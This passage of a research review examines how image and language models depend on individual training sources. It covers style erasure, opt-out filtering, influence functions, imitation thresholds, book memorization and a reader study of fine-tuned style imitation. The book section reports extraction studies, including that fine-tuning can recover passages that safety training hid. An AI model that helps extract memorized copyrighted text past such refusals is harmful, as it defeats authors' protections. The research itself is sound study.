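|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 29.2 | – | – | – | – |
| MACE | 27.7 | 65.8 | 69.8 | 83.4 | 75.4 |
| SPM | 24.8 | 62.3 | 32.3 | 58.3 | 61.5 |
| AdaVD | 24.9 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| CARE | 23.6 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 8.6 | 4.8 |

CARE removed the most of the target style and changed other artists' styles the least, except for Warhol's, where its FID was slightly higher than AdaVD's. It was less effective on Picasso, where the CLIP score fell only from 29.06 to 26.99. The study gives no CLIP score for pictures by a model that never learned the style, so it is hard to say how close either result is to complete removal.

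A developer might have to remove many artists at once. MACE (2024) reports a test that erased 100 artists while trying to keep 100 others. Upman and colleagues erased at most three targets together, all cartoon characters. When they erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse in one edit, CARE did better than AdaVD on Snoopy but left more of Mickey, with a CLIP score of 22.55 against 19.93. Artists with fewer pictures in the training data than the model needs to imitate them, a number researchers call the imitation threshold, would not need erasing.

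### Swapping components to find where erasure happens

If a few parts of the network carried an artist's style, a developer could edit those parts and leave the rest alone. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, tested this on 73 artist styles, 100 objects and 100 celebrities. They erased each one from Stable Diffusion with a weight-editing method called SPEED. Then they returned to the original model and replaced one of its 16 cross-attention layers at a time with the edited version, recording how much of the target disappeared:

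E_u = R(original) − R(original with edited layer u)

R measures how strongly the target appears in the generated pictures. Setting negative values of E_u to zero and dividing each result by the total gives each layer's share of the erasure effect.

| Share of the effect | Artist styles | Objects | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important layer | 21% | 26% | 72% |
| Top three layers | 48% | 54% | 84% |
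| Top five layers | 66% | 70% | 89% |

If all 16 layers mattered equally, the top layer would account for about 6% of the effect. The effect is spread across the equivalent of 11.2 equally important layers for styles, 10.2 for objects and 3.7 for celebrities. Styles therefore seem hard to remove with a small edit, much as memorized text is hard to localize in language models.

However, most of the contrast is between celebrities and everything else, and part of it may come from how they were measured. Zhang and colleagues scored celebrities with a face detector but styles and objects with CLIP. A detector may abruptly stop recognising a face after one layer changes, while a CLIP score declines gradually. Random variation could also make the style results look more spread out, because negative values count as zero and noise can therefore only add to the apparent share of a layer that does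 nothing. Comparing styles with objects is fairer, and the top layer's share differs between them by only five percentage points. All the edits used SPEED, and another method might distribute its changes differently.

Zhang and colleagues next measured how the damage was distributed across other concepts. For each of 50 artists and 50 objects, they chose 24 other concepts: eight closely related to the target, eight less so and eight distant. They compared pictures of these concepts before and after the edit, combining measures of content with the style-similarity network from Somepalli and colleagues. For objects, 39% of the total damage fell on close concepts and 29% on distant ones. For styles, the split was almost even, at 35% and 33%. A second measure of style, based on texture, gave a similar pattern.

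So damage from erasing a style spread further, in relative terms, than damage from erasing an object. This may partly reflect how the researchers chose the "distant" concepts for each group. Concepts distant from a painter's style were still kinds of picture-making, such as pop-art prints, and may share colour and line with it, while concepts distant from an object came from unrelated categories.

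### Why some methods report little damage

CARE's low FIDs are compatible with the wide spread of damage from SPEED, because damage can be both small and widespread. FID measures the size of the damage, while Zhang and colleagues report how it is distributed. CARE's own results may show the same pattern. After it erased Van Gogh, Warhol's style changed most and Monet's, which is much closer to Van Gogh's, changed least. This is only suggestive, because FIDs for different artists are not strictly comparable.

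SPEED changes weights that every prompt uses, whereas AdaVD and CARE have a gate that stays nearly closed when a prompt names an artist other than Van Gogh. With these two methods, other artists' styles therefore stay almost unchanged whether or not the method has isolated what is specific to Van Gogh. Both also leave his style in the weights. Erased styles can often be recovered whichever method a developer uses.

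Some of the difference comes from the metrics. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested AdaVD on closely related dog breeds. After it erased the bluetick, a breed of hound, a classifier's accuracy on the other breeds fell to 61% of its original level. Yet the average match between pictures and prompts was almost unchanged, at 35.03 compared with 34.98, and a measure of image quality similar to FID also changed little. The pictures were still good pictures of dogs, but many no longer showed the right breed. An equivalent failure for styles would be a model that still produced attractive Impressionist landscapes but no longer distinguished Monet's style from Pissarro's. A test on four artists as different as Picasso, Monet, Warhol and Caravaggio is unlikely to reveal this failure.

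Results for target removal also differ by measure and by study. Zhang and colleagues compared eight methods on seven artists, including their own method, CAPE, which filters out style during generation. MACE lowered the CLIP score most, by 4.88 points on average, ESD produced the largest change as measured by the style-similarity network, and CAPE changed texture most. In the figures that Upman and colleagues cite, MACE lowered the CLIP score for Van Gogh by only 1.5 points. The two studies used different artists and prompts, so a ranking from one may not hold elsewhere.

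CAPE also gives some evidence on whether style can be separated from content. For each request, it generates features for three prompts: the original, one with the same artist but different content, and one with the same content but a different artist. It then looks for directions that the first two share but the first and third do not. On new prompts, these directions scored 10.157 for capturing style and 10.170 for capturing content. Leaving out the penalty for content hardly changed either score. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that style and content overlap heavily in the model, since an apple painted in Van Gogh's style also has a different shape from one in Monet's.

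They expect CAPE to work best on brushstrokes, texture and local colour, and to have more trouble with artists known for distorted figures or unusual composition. Harrow's habit of ending chapters on the weather is more like composition than brushstrokes. A method that removed only the clipped dialogue would leave the weather endings, and a judge reading one passage at a time, as PSALM's does, would probably miss them.

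## How much an ability depends on any one source

Leaving Harrow out of the training data would weaken the detective model only slightly if it can learn the same things from the other 49 authors. The most direct way to find out is to train one model with a source and another without it, then compare them. When that is too expensive, researchers correlate what the training data contain with what a model can do, or use a single trained model to estimate what removing a document would have changed.

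### Image models trained on separate photographs

If a model has learned only the category, it should not matter which examples it learned from. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) tested this with photographs of celebrities. They trained two diffusion models on sets with no photographs in common, then had both generate pictures from the same random noise. They repeated this with sets ranging from 1 to 100,000 photographs.

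With up to 100 photographs in each set, the two models almost exactly reproduced pictures from their own sets. With 1,000, the output still resembled a training photograph but was distorted in places. With 100,000, the models generated nearly identical faces that no longer resembled photographs in either set, so replacing every source had made almost no visible difference.

The sources here are photographs, not people. CelebA has about 20 photographs of each celebrity on average, so the two sets may have included many of the same people. The models also trained without captions, so they could not learn to connect a name with a face the way an image generator connects "Van Gogh" with a style. The equivalent result for fiction would be two models trained on different detective writers producing nearly the same story from the same prompt.

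The lack of copying is surprising because a diffusion model that minimized its training loss perfectly could only regenerate its training pictures. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that models learn to generate good new pictures long before they reach that point. They trained a model with 4 million parameters on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. The generated pictures became good after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the set. Copying began after roughly 300 steps per photograph, which is about 300,000 steps for 1,024 photographs and nearly 10 million for 32,768. Developers can avoid copying by stopping training between these two points, and the interval is longer with more data.

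In one version, every training step used the whole set, so after a given number of steps each model had processed every photograph equally often. Copying still began later with larger sets, so repetition alone does not explain the delay. Bonnaire and colleagues think the delay occurs because networks learn smooth functions first, and the smooth part of the solution is nearly the same for any large sample of faces. The fine detail that would reproduce individual photographs takes longer to learn.

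Two of their other results limit how far a developer can rely on early stopping. Larger models reached both points sooner, so a number of training steps that is safe for a small model may be too many for a large one. The loss on training photographs also fell below the loss on new ones some time before copying began, so a model can hold a detectable trace of its sources while generating only new faces.

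### An image model trained with almost no art

Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, removed nearly a whole category from the training data. They trained a text-to-image model, first called Art-Free and now Blank Canvas Diffusion, on the 9.11 million photographs left after they filtered out pictures whose captions or contents suggested art. They inspected 10,000 of these and found art in 71, mostly sculptures, logos and installations, and no paintings. At that rate, the full set would contain about 65,000 pictures with art. They estimate that Stable Diffusion 1.4 trained on more than 191 million such pictures.

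The researchers then trained a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, for each of 17 artists, using 9 to 50 of the artist's paintings. In a user study, people compared the results with pictures from Stable Diffusion prompted with the artist's name, and 76% of the time they judged the adapter's results closer to the artist's style. This comparison favours the adapter, which was trained specifically on that artist's paintings. In a fairer test, both models had an adapter and restyled existing pictures, and they did about equally well. So with this method, earlier exposure to millions of artworks added little.

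The result depends on the method, though. StyleAligned, which transfers style from a reference picture without further training, had a style score of 0.47 with Stable Diffusion and 0.22 with the art-free model. People also preferred StyleAligned on Stable Diffusion to the art-free model with its adapter, which they chose 31.5% of the time.

The adapter's own style score was 0.34, well below 0.5, the level under which Somepalli and colleagues suggest a style is absent. That cut-off does not apply directly here, because Ren and colleagues averaged the similarity to each painting, which gives lower numbers than comparing pictures with an artist's prototype. The low score is still a reason to give the user study more weight than the style score.

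The experiment suggests that a model can learn most of what it needs to imitate a painter from ordinary photographs, and the rest from a few dozen paintings. This is discouraging for artists who object to imitation, because even if a painter's work is left out of the original training data, someone can add the style later by fine-tuning.

### Language models trained without sites that opt out

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues tested the effect of leaving whole websites out of training data. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. One model used all the sites, and another left out those that had used a file called robots.txt to ask AI companies' crawlers to stay away by January 2025. The omitted sites held 8% of the tokens.

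On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5% and the filtered model 42.8%. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, about another 4% of the tokens, the average was 42.6%. Scores on individual tests varied much more. The filtered model scored 5.3 points higher on WinoGrande, which probably reflects chance differences between single training runs. The experiment therefore rules out a large loss of general competence, but not a small one.

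Specialised knowledge may depend more on the missing sites. Fan and colleagues took a filtered model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without the removed medical sites. Adding those sites raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.0% on biomedical research questions, and from 44.5% to 46.9% on a test of health and science claims. Adding mathematics and science sites also raised the second score, by 1.1 points, so part of the medical gain may be noise. A shorter version of the experiment showed no consistent gain from medical sites. A gap in medicine is still plausible, because a few large publishers supply much of the specialised text and other sites may not cover the same material.

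Removing a site from a corpus does not remove everything the site published. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a long run of text (a 50-gram) with a *New York Times* article. After filtering, 0.267% still did, largely because other sites had republished the articles. These remaining copies may be part of the reason the removal had so little effect.

*Apertus* describes applying websites' crawler blocks retroactively to the web data used to train the released models. But without a second version also trained on the blocked sites, nobody can measure how much the filtering reduced the models' abilities.

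### Removing a fact from every source

Researchers can avoid the problem of republication by removing content wherever it appears. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this for facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland". They trained one model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that mentioned both names in a fact. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two. Among facts that had appeared in at least ten sentences, accuracy fell from 20.5% to 17.3%.

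That small drop understates how much changed. The full model got about 660 of these 3,221 facts right, and the filtered model got 261 of those, or 40%, wrong. But the filtered model also got roughly 160 facts right that the full model had missed. Some of these gains came from removing competing answers. For instance, with "Warsaw" largely gone from the training data, the model could correctly give "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. An average score can therefore make a model look far less dependent on the removed text than it was.

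For grammar, the drop was sometimes much larger. One test covered words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore". When the researchers removed sentences containing this pattern, accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. So a model can lose a general skill when the text that shows it most directly is removed. Unlike Fan and colleagues' experiment, this one removed the relevant text from every source at once.

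Deleting only the sentences that state a fact may not stop a model from learning it. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes an English model trained further on Persian text. When the researchers left out Persian sentences containing both the subject and the object of a fact, one measure of factual recall was still 30.1%. When they left out every sentence that mentioned the subject, it fell to 24.4%, close to the original English model's 24.1%. Removing a similar amount of other text had almost no effect. This suggests that if the sentence naming the sister as the murderer were deleted from the harbourmaster novel, a model might still work out the answer from other passages about her.

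### The imitation threshold

Training a series of image models on different numbers of one artist's pictures would show how many a model needs to imitate that artist's style. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimate that this could cost $10 million for a single artist. They instead estimate the number by comparing many artists within existing models.

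They first counted the training pictures for each of 400 art styles, most of them named after artists, by searching the captions for the name and using a classifier to check whether each picture matched. The check matters because, on average, only about 60% of pictures whose captions named an artist or person showed that style or face. Next they generated 1,000 pictures for each name and scored their average similarity to the training pictures, using the style network from Somepalli and colleagues. Finally, they sorted the names by number of training pictures, used a change-detection algorithm to find where the average score shifts, and took the first shift as the threshold. They did the same for faces with a face-recognition network.

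| Model | Classical art | Modern art | Politicians' faces | Celebrities' faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 112 | 198 | 234 | 364 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 185 | 241 | 369 | 527 |

Verma and colleagues summarize these results as a range of 200 to 600 pictures and conclude that the models cannot imitate anything that appears fewer than 200 times, although their figures for art go as low as 112. The journal version, *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2025), adds a fourth model and a third training dataset and widens the range to 200 to 700.

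Interpreting the threshold as a cause of imitation requires three assumptions. The first is that artists within a set are interchangeable, so that the result for one artist with 500 pictures shows what would have happened to another with 500. Verma and colleagues tested this by comparing names whose counts differed by less than ten, and found average score differences close to zero. But positive and negative differences cancel in such an average, so it would be near zero even if the artists differed widely.

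They also assume that nothing else affects both the number of pictures and the imitation score. Fame could, because a famous painter has more pictures online and also more imitators, whose work may teach the model the same style. Finally, they assume that every picture contributes equally, but they give a counterexample. The model poorly imitated the face of a celebrity with 706 training pictures, only six of which show her alone.

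Most of the names that the model could imitate despite a low picture count had aliases. The painter Gustav Adolf Mossa seemed to have 19 pictures, but another 15,850 had captions that called him just "Mossa". A developer who relied on the first count would have wrongly concluded that the model could not imitate him.

An art expert rated pictures for 20 styles, half of them below the threshold, and agreed with the threshold's prediction in 95% of cases. This is good evidence that imitation becomes more likely with more pictures, but it does not establish a sharp threshold, because the algorithm fits a series of flat steps to the scores and can place a step where they rise gradually.

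*When Style Similarity Scores Fail* (2026) later tested the network behind these style scores on pictures from four newer image generators, prompted with artists' names. When a picture meant to imitate Goya scored closer to Goya's work than to any other artist's, the score showed only that the picture looked like an etching, not that it imitated Goya. Both Verma and colleagues and Ren and colleagues used this network, so their scores may partly measure a technique that many artists share.

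The threshold also applies only to artists in a model's original training data. Ren and colleagues needed no more than 50 paintings to train an adapter for one artist, so a count below 200 offers no protection against someone who fine-tunes the model on that artist's work.

### How influence functions work

To estimate how much one training image affected another, Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of small models on random subsets. *Influence functions* estimate the effect from a single trained model. If z is a training document and q is a test passage, removing z should change the loss on q by about

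(1/n) × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

In this formula, n is the number of training documents, ∇L is the gradient of the loss on one text, and H is the curvature of the average training loss. The score is high when the same parameter changes would lower the loss on both texts. Multiplying by H⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the training loss is nearly flat, because a single document can move the parameters further in those directions.

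Suppose a model has only one parameter, its prediction of a chapter's length in thousands of words, and its loss is half the squared error. It trains on ten chapters that average 5, so training sets the prediction to 5. Each gradient is the prediction minus the true length, and the curvature is 1. The gradient is −2 for a test chapter of length 7 and −4.5 for a Harrow chapter of length 9.5 in the training data. The formula gives (−2 × −4.5) / 10 = 0.9, so removing the Harrow chapter should raise the test loss by 0.9. Retraining without it lowers the prediction to 4.5, and the test loss actually rises by 1.125, from 2 to 3.125. For a training chapter of length 2, the formula gives −0.6, so removing that chapter would lower the test loss.

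A language model has billions of parameters, so researchers have to approximate H, often with a version of the K-FAC method that Merullo and colleagues used to edit memorized text. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. For these models, the score is better understood as the effect of slightly reducing a document's weight than as a prediction of what retraining would do.

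### Factual answers and mathematical procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to compare facts with skills in two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they scored 5 million training documents by their influence on its answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple math questions, such as finding the slope of a line.

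The models mostly drew on different documents for each factual question. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions in the smaller model and 30% in the larger one, which was given more obscure questions. The figures for mathematical questions were 7% and zero. The 5 million documents included worked steps for at least 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so the answers were not simply missing from the data.

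The documents that most influenced mathematical answers often showed how to do the calculation. For every slope question, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included at least one with the formula or with code that applied it. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the numbers differed. Individual documents usually had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer.

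A developer would hope for this pattern, because a skill that many documents teach should survive the loss of any one of them. But Ruis and colleagues scored only a small sample of the training data, so they may have missed rare documents with a large effect. They think this unlikely, partly because the documents they found were so relevant. They also checked by retraining that removing influential documents lowers accuracy, but only for fine-tuning data, not pretraining data. Results on simple calculations with a standard formula also reveal little about skills like plotting a mystery, which authors may teach in quite different ways.

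Newer work tests influence functions against models trained without the relevant text. Sindlinger and colleagues looked at facts that their full model had learned and their filtered model had not. They used K-FAC to rank the ten most influential sentences for each fact. For the Wikipedia model, only 19% of these sentences mentioned both names in the fact, while 66% mentioned just one. Some sentences with just one name may still have helped, since frequent mentions of Paris make "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about capitals. But anyone who used these scores to decide which author to pay for a fact would often choose the wrong one. The method did much better on one grammatical pattern, which appeared in up to 86% of the top sentences.

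Influence scores look more reliable for large groups of sentences. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 15 grammatical patterns in small models trained on Wikipedia. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. After retraining, accuracy on the pattern fell by a median of 12 percentage points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

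Removing the sentences chosen for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, and on other patterns by 0.3. So a general skill can depend heavily on a small part of the training data, even when no sentence in that part shows the skill directly. But that part contained tens of thousands of sentences, and the experiment did not test whether any one article mattered.

### Comparing answers with counts in the training data

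Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared facts with skills by counting phrases instead. They paired phrases from a question with related phrases from its answer, then searched the Pile, a public training corpus of about 207 billion tokens, for documents containing both:

P(answer phrase | question phrase) = count of both in the same document / count of the question phrase

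If "the harbourmaster's killer" appeared 40 times and "his sister" appeared in the same document 30 of those times, the estimate would be 75%. Wang and colleagues call this a *task-gram* model. They then checked whether Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, ranked the phrase pairs in the same order. A strong correlation suggests that a model's answers follow the frequencies in its training data.

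The correlation for trivia questions was above 0.35 in the best version of the test and rose with model size. It was not significant for translation or school mathematics. Larger models also produced more translations with phrase pairs that never occurred together in the training data. These results agree with Ruis and colleagues' finding that facts depend more closely on particular text than procedures do. The mathematics result is weak evidence, though, because the Pythia models got fewer than 5% of those problems right.

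How often a fact appears in the training data also doesn't show how much the model depends on any one source for it. A model's knowledge of a fact that appears in 10,000 documents may correlate closely with the counts, yet the model would still know the fact if any one of those documents were missing. The task-gram test can show that a model learned an answer from repeated associations in its data, but not that Harrow or any other single author supplied it.

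### When removing a source changes nothing

Suppose Harrow and two other authors all use an alibi that depends on a stopped clock, and a model can learn the trick from any one of them. Removing any one of them from the training data has no measured effect, although the three together supply the whole ability. If the other two had already opted out, removing Harrow would remove the trick. A small effect shows that a source is redundant given the rest of the data, and that effect can change as more sources opt out.

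A source can leave traces in a model even when it has little effect on the model's abilities. Fan and colleagues gave their models the openings of *New York Times* articles and compared the continuations with the originals. The longest exact match was on average 8% shorter for the model trained without opted-out sites than for the model trained on everything, though the two scored almost the same on general tests. The model trained on everything had kept some of the newspaper's wording that it did not need for those tests. It also did slightly better on factual questions about the articles (28.9% against 27.5%), but with 1,000 questions that difference could be chance.

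## What released models reveal about books and personal styles

Researchers can rarely retrain a released model without a particular book, so they test how much of the book it can reproduce. These tests are most precise on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because researchers can compute the exact probability of every token.

### How much of a book a model can reproduce

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, an unauthorized collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used as training data. They picked 100 books at random and chose the other 100 by hand, including popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

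They repeated their 50-token extraction test every ten characters through each book, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. The test doesn't require generating text, because running a passage through the model once gives the probability of each token. At each position they kept only the 40 most likely tokens and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, as a common method of generating text does. If the correct token at any position is not among the 40, the passage's probability is zero.

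Dividing 1 by the probability gives the expected number of attempts needed to produce the passage. One *Gatsby* passage had a probability of 35.2% in a Llama 1 model, so it would take about three attempts. Cooper and colleagues then calculated how much of each book these passages cover:

coverage(τ) = characters in continuations with probability of at least τ / all characters in the book

The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors in the case against Meta.

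| Model | Book | Coverage at τ = 1% | At τ = 10% | At τ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

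At the usual threshold of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 96% of *Harry Potter* and almost all of Orwell's *1984*. But it had memorized only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, and its coverage of most of the 200 books was below 2%. An average over many books can therefore hide a few that the model has memorized almost entirely.

A model with high coverage of a book may still be unable to recite it from start to finish, because the test supplies 50 tokens of the real text each time. Llama 3.1 70B, however, generated a nearly exact copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book from its first few words.

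Repetition probably explains much of the contrast between books, as it did in Hubble, since famous books are widely quoted and copied online. But models of similar size also differ on the same book. Llama 3.1 70B covered 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B. The developers of Qwen and DeepSeek have not disclosed whether they used Books3. Meta used it for all the Llama models tested, and the newer ones typically memorized more than older ones of similar size. So including a book in the training data does not determine how much of it a model memorizes. Cooper and colleagues did not compare the models' writing ability, so their results don't show whether memorizing less made it worse.

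To check for false positives, they ran the test on books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. Low coverage is weaker evidence, because longer prompts can reveal more memorized text. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

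### Commercial models and ordinary requests

Some commercial models have also memorized nearly whole books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models from 2025, mostly on books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily. They counted only long, nearly exact matches. They recovered at least 94% of two books still in copyright from one model, but most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Those low figures may partly reflect refusals, so they do not show how much text the models store.

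*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial models can reproduce up to 85–90% of some books after further fine-tuning. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) disputes this figure because it adds up matches as short as five words, whereas researchers usually require about 37. A model can match five words by chance or by rearranging words from the prompt. In 24 of the 243 results in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no single output matched its passage for more than 20 words. Cooper accepts the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as genuine. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* is therefore good evidence that safety training can hide memorized passages without removing them, but not that the models store most of each book.

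Models reproduce much less training text for people who aren't trying to extract it. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, gave three open models either ordinary sentences or the openings of training documents. The longest match with the training data averaged 13 to 18 tokens after ordinary sentences and 25 to 32 after the openings. With no prompt, the models often reproduced as much text as they did after the openings, but most of it was licences, code and templates.

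*StoryScope* (2026) found a similar result for fiction. It compared 50,672 stories by recent commercial models with matching stories by people and flagged only 0.70% for shared text. This suggests that a model can write new stories without reciting much, though the comparison would miss text copied from other stories.

### Characters and events without the wording

A story can use Harrow's plot without repeating any of the sentences. *CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with 118 novels that have published study guides. The researchers gave each model the beginning of a story based on one event in a novel and asked it to write an original story. An automated judge then checked the model's story for 20 key events from the novel, and the researchers searched it for characters' names, excluding names already in the prompt.

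The table's figures for events and characters are the shares of stories that passed thresholds of five events and three characters, respectively. Verbatim copying, measured in a separate test on 16 books, is the share of 50-word continuations that nearly matched the original. Fact recall is a score from 0 to 100 on questions about those books.

| Model | Verbatim copying | Events | Characters | Fact recall |
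|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% | 18.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% | 40.0 |
| Llama 3 70B with exact copying blocked | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% | 40.0 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% | 30.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 36.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 41.9 |

Rejecting any token that would complete a copied phrase prevented nearly all verbatim copying but had almost no effect on the copying of events, characters or facts. With this method, the detective model could no longer reproduce the harbourmaster novel's text but could still reproduce its plot, in which the sister kills the harbourmaster with a mooring rope. GPT-4 Turbo copied less text than GPT-3.5 Turbo but more events and characters, so a low verbatim score doesn't mean that a model copies little of the other material.

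Llama 3 70B Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, did less of every type of copying than the base model. Its fact recall fell much less than its copying, so it kept much of what it knew about the books. This kind of training does not always reduce both verbatim and event copying. In Mixtral 8x7B, it cut verbatim copying from 1.0% to 0.1% but raised event copying from 1.3% to 2.0%.

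The results for events are less reliable than those for characters. Human annotators confirmed only 68% of the events the judge marked as present, compared with 93% of the characters. A story that starts from a scene in a novel may also reach similar events by chance, and Chen and colleagues did not measure how often this happens with novels the models had never seen. After fine-tuning, Scharrenberg and Sun's PSALM scores for plot and character rose from near zero to above 0.9, but most of the outputs contained the original passages word for word.

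*Anchored Decoding* (2026) reports that a newer method of choosing each token can also reduce non-literal copying, and that it balanced originality and fluency better than the alternatives tested. The paper leaves a fuller evaluation to later work.

### A reader study of fifty authors

The best evidence on prose style comes from people who compared imitations without knowing who or what had written them. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words imitating 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Kazuo Ishiguro, Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Ernest Hemingway.

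GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers: 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style and an outline of what to write. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works, except the passages it would later imitate.

The 28 writers served as expert judges but never judged their own work. Another 516 readers with college degrees gave a more general view. In each comparison, judges saw a passage by a person and one by a model. When judging style, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the closer imitation. When judging quality, they chose the better writing.

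The table gives odds ratios, where values above 1 favour the models. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the model's passage by the odds of choosing the person's, so it makes preferences look larger than they are. A ratio of 8.16 means that the model won about 74% of comparisons, whereas ordinary odds of 8.16 to 1 would mean 89%. The percentages in brackets show the share of comparisons the model won.

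| Readers | Judged on | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Experts | Quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers | Style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers | Quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

Experts strongly preferred human writing to the prompted models' writing, but they preferred the models' writing after the models were fine-tuned. This reversal was large for style but modest for quality (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio: 1.16 to 3.02). General readers already slightly preferred the prompted models' writing, though they agreed with one another only a little more than expected by chance.

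The fine-tuned models did not copy the authors' passages. Their Rouge-L scores against those passages ranged from 0.16 to 0.23, close to the 0.18 that Xu and colleagues found for unrelated text. A model can therefore imitate style strongly even when tests detect almost no copied text.

Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The writers in the study would charge about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, although the model's raw text would still need a lot of editing to become a novel. Imitations were not noticeably better for authors with more training text. At the study's prices, training once on Harrow's million tokens and generating a novel's worth of text would cost about $28.

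The prompted models wrote literary prose that general readers liked but experts found a poor match for the named author. For general readers, then, the models come close to category competence without much source specificity. But nobody had deliberately suppressed the authors' styles, so the study does not test a suppression method. As with the image model trained on almost no art, anyone who could fine-tune the model could add a style later, in this case for a few hundred dollars at most.

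Some of the gain may not be specific to the author. An automated detector flagged 97% of the prompted models' passages as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned models' passages, and fine-tuning also reduced clichés. Training on any good novelist might have removed those habits and made the passages seem closer to the target. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking readers to compare imitations of Atwood from a model fine-tuned on her work with those from a model fine-tuned on Ishiguro's.

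The fine-tuned models also had more text to learn from than the human writers, who received only 20 excerpts. As in PSALM, the passages were too short to show habits such as ending chapters with the weather.

### Refusing a living artist's style

Some companies try to prevent imitation by refusing requests for it. GPT-4o's image generator refuses requests for pictures "in the style of a living artist", according to its safety document, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*. OpenAI had a similar rule for DALL·E 3 in 2023. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*, the company said that it still blocked the styles of individual living artists but permitted "broader studio styles". The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*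 gives creative fan work as the reason for permitting studio styles.

This distinction resembles the one between a source and a category, but a studio's style can owe a lot to one living person, as Studio Ghibli's does to its co-founder Hayao Miyazaki. The Decoder also found that ChatGPT applied the rule unevenly, refusing some requests for Ghibli-style pictures and fulfilling others.

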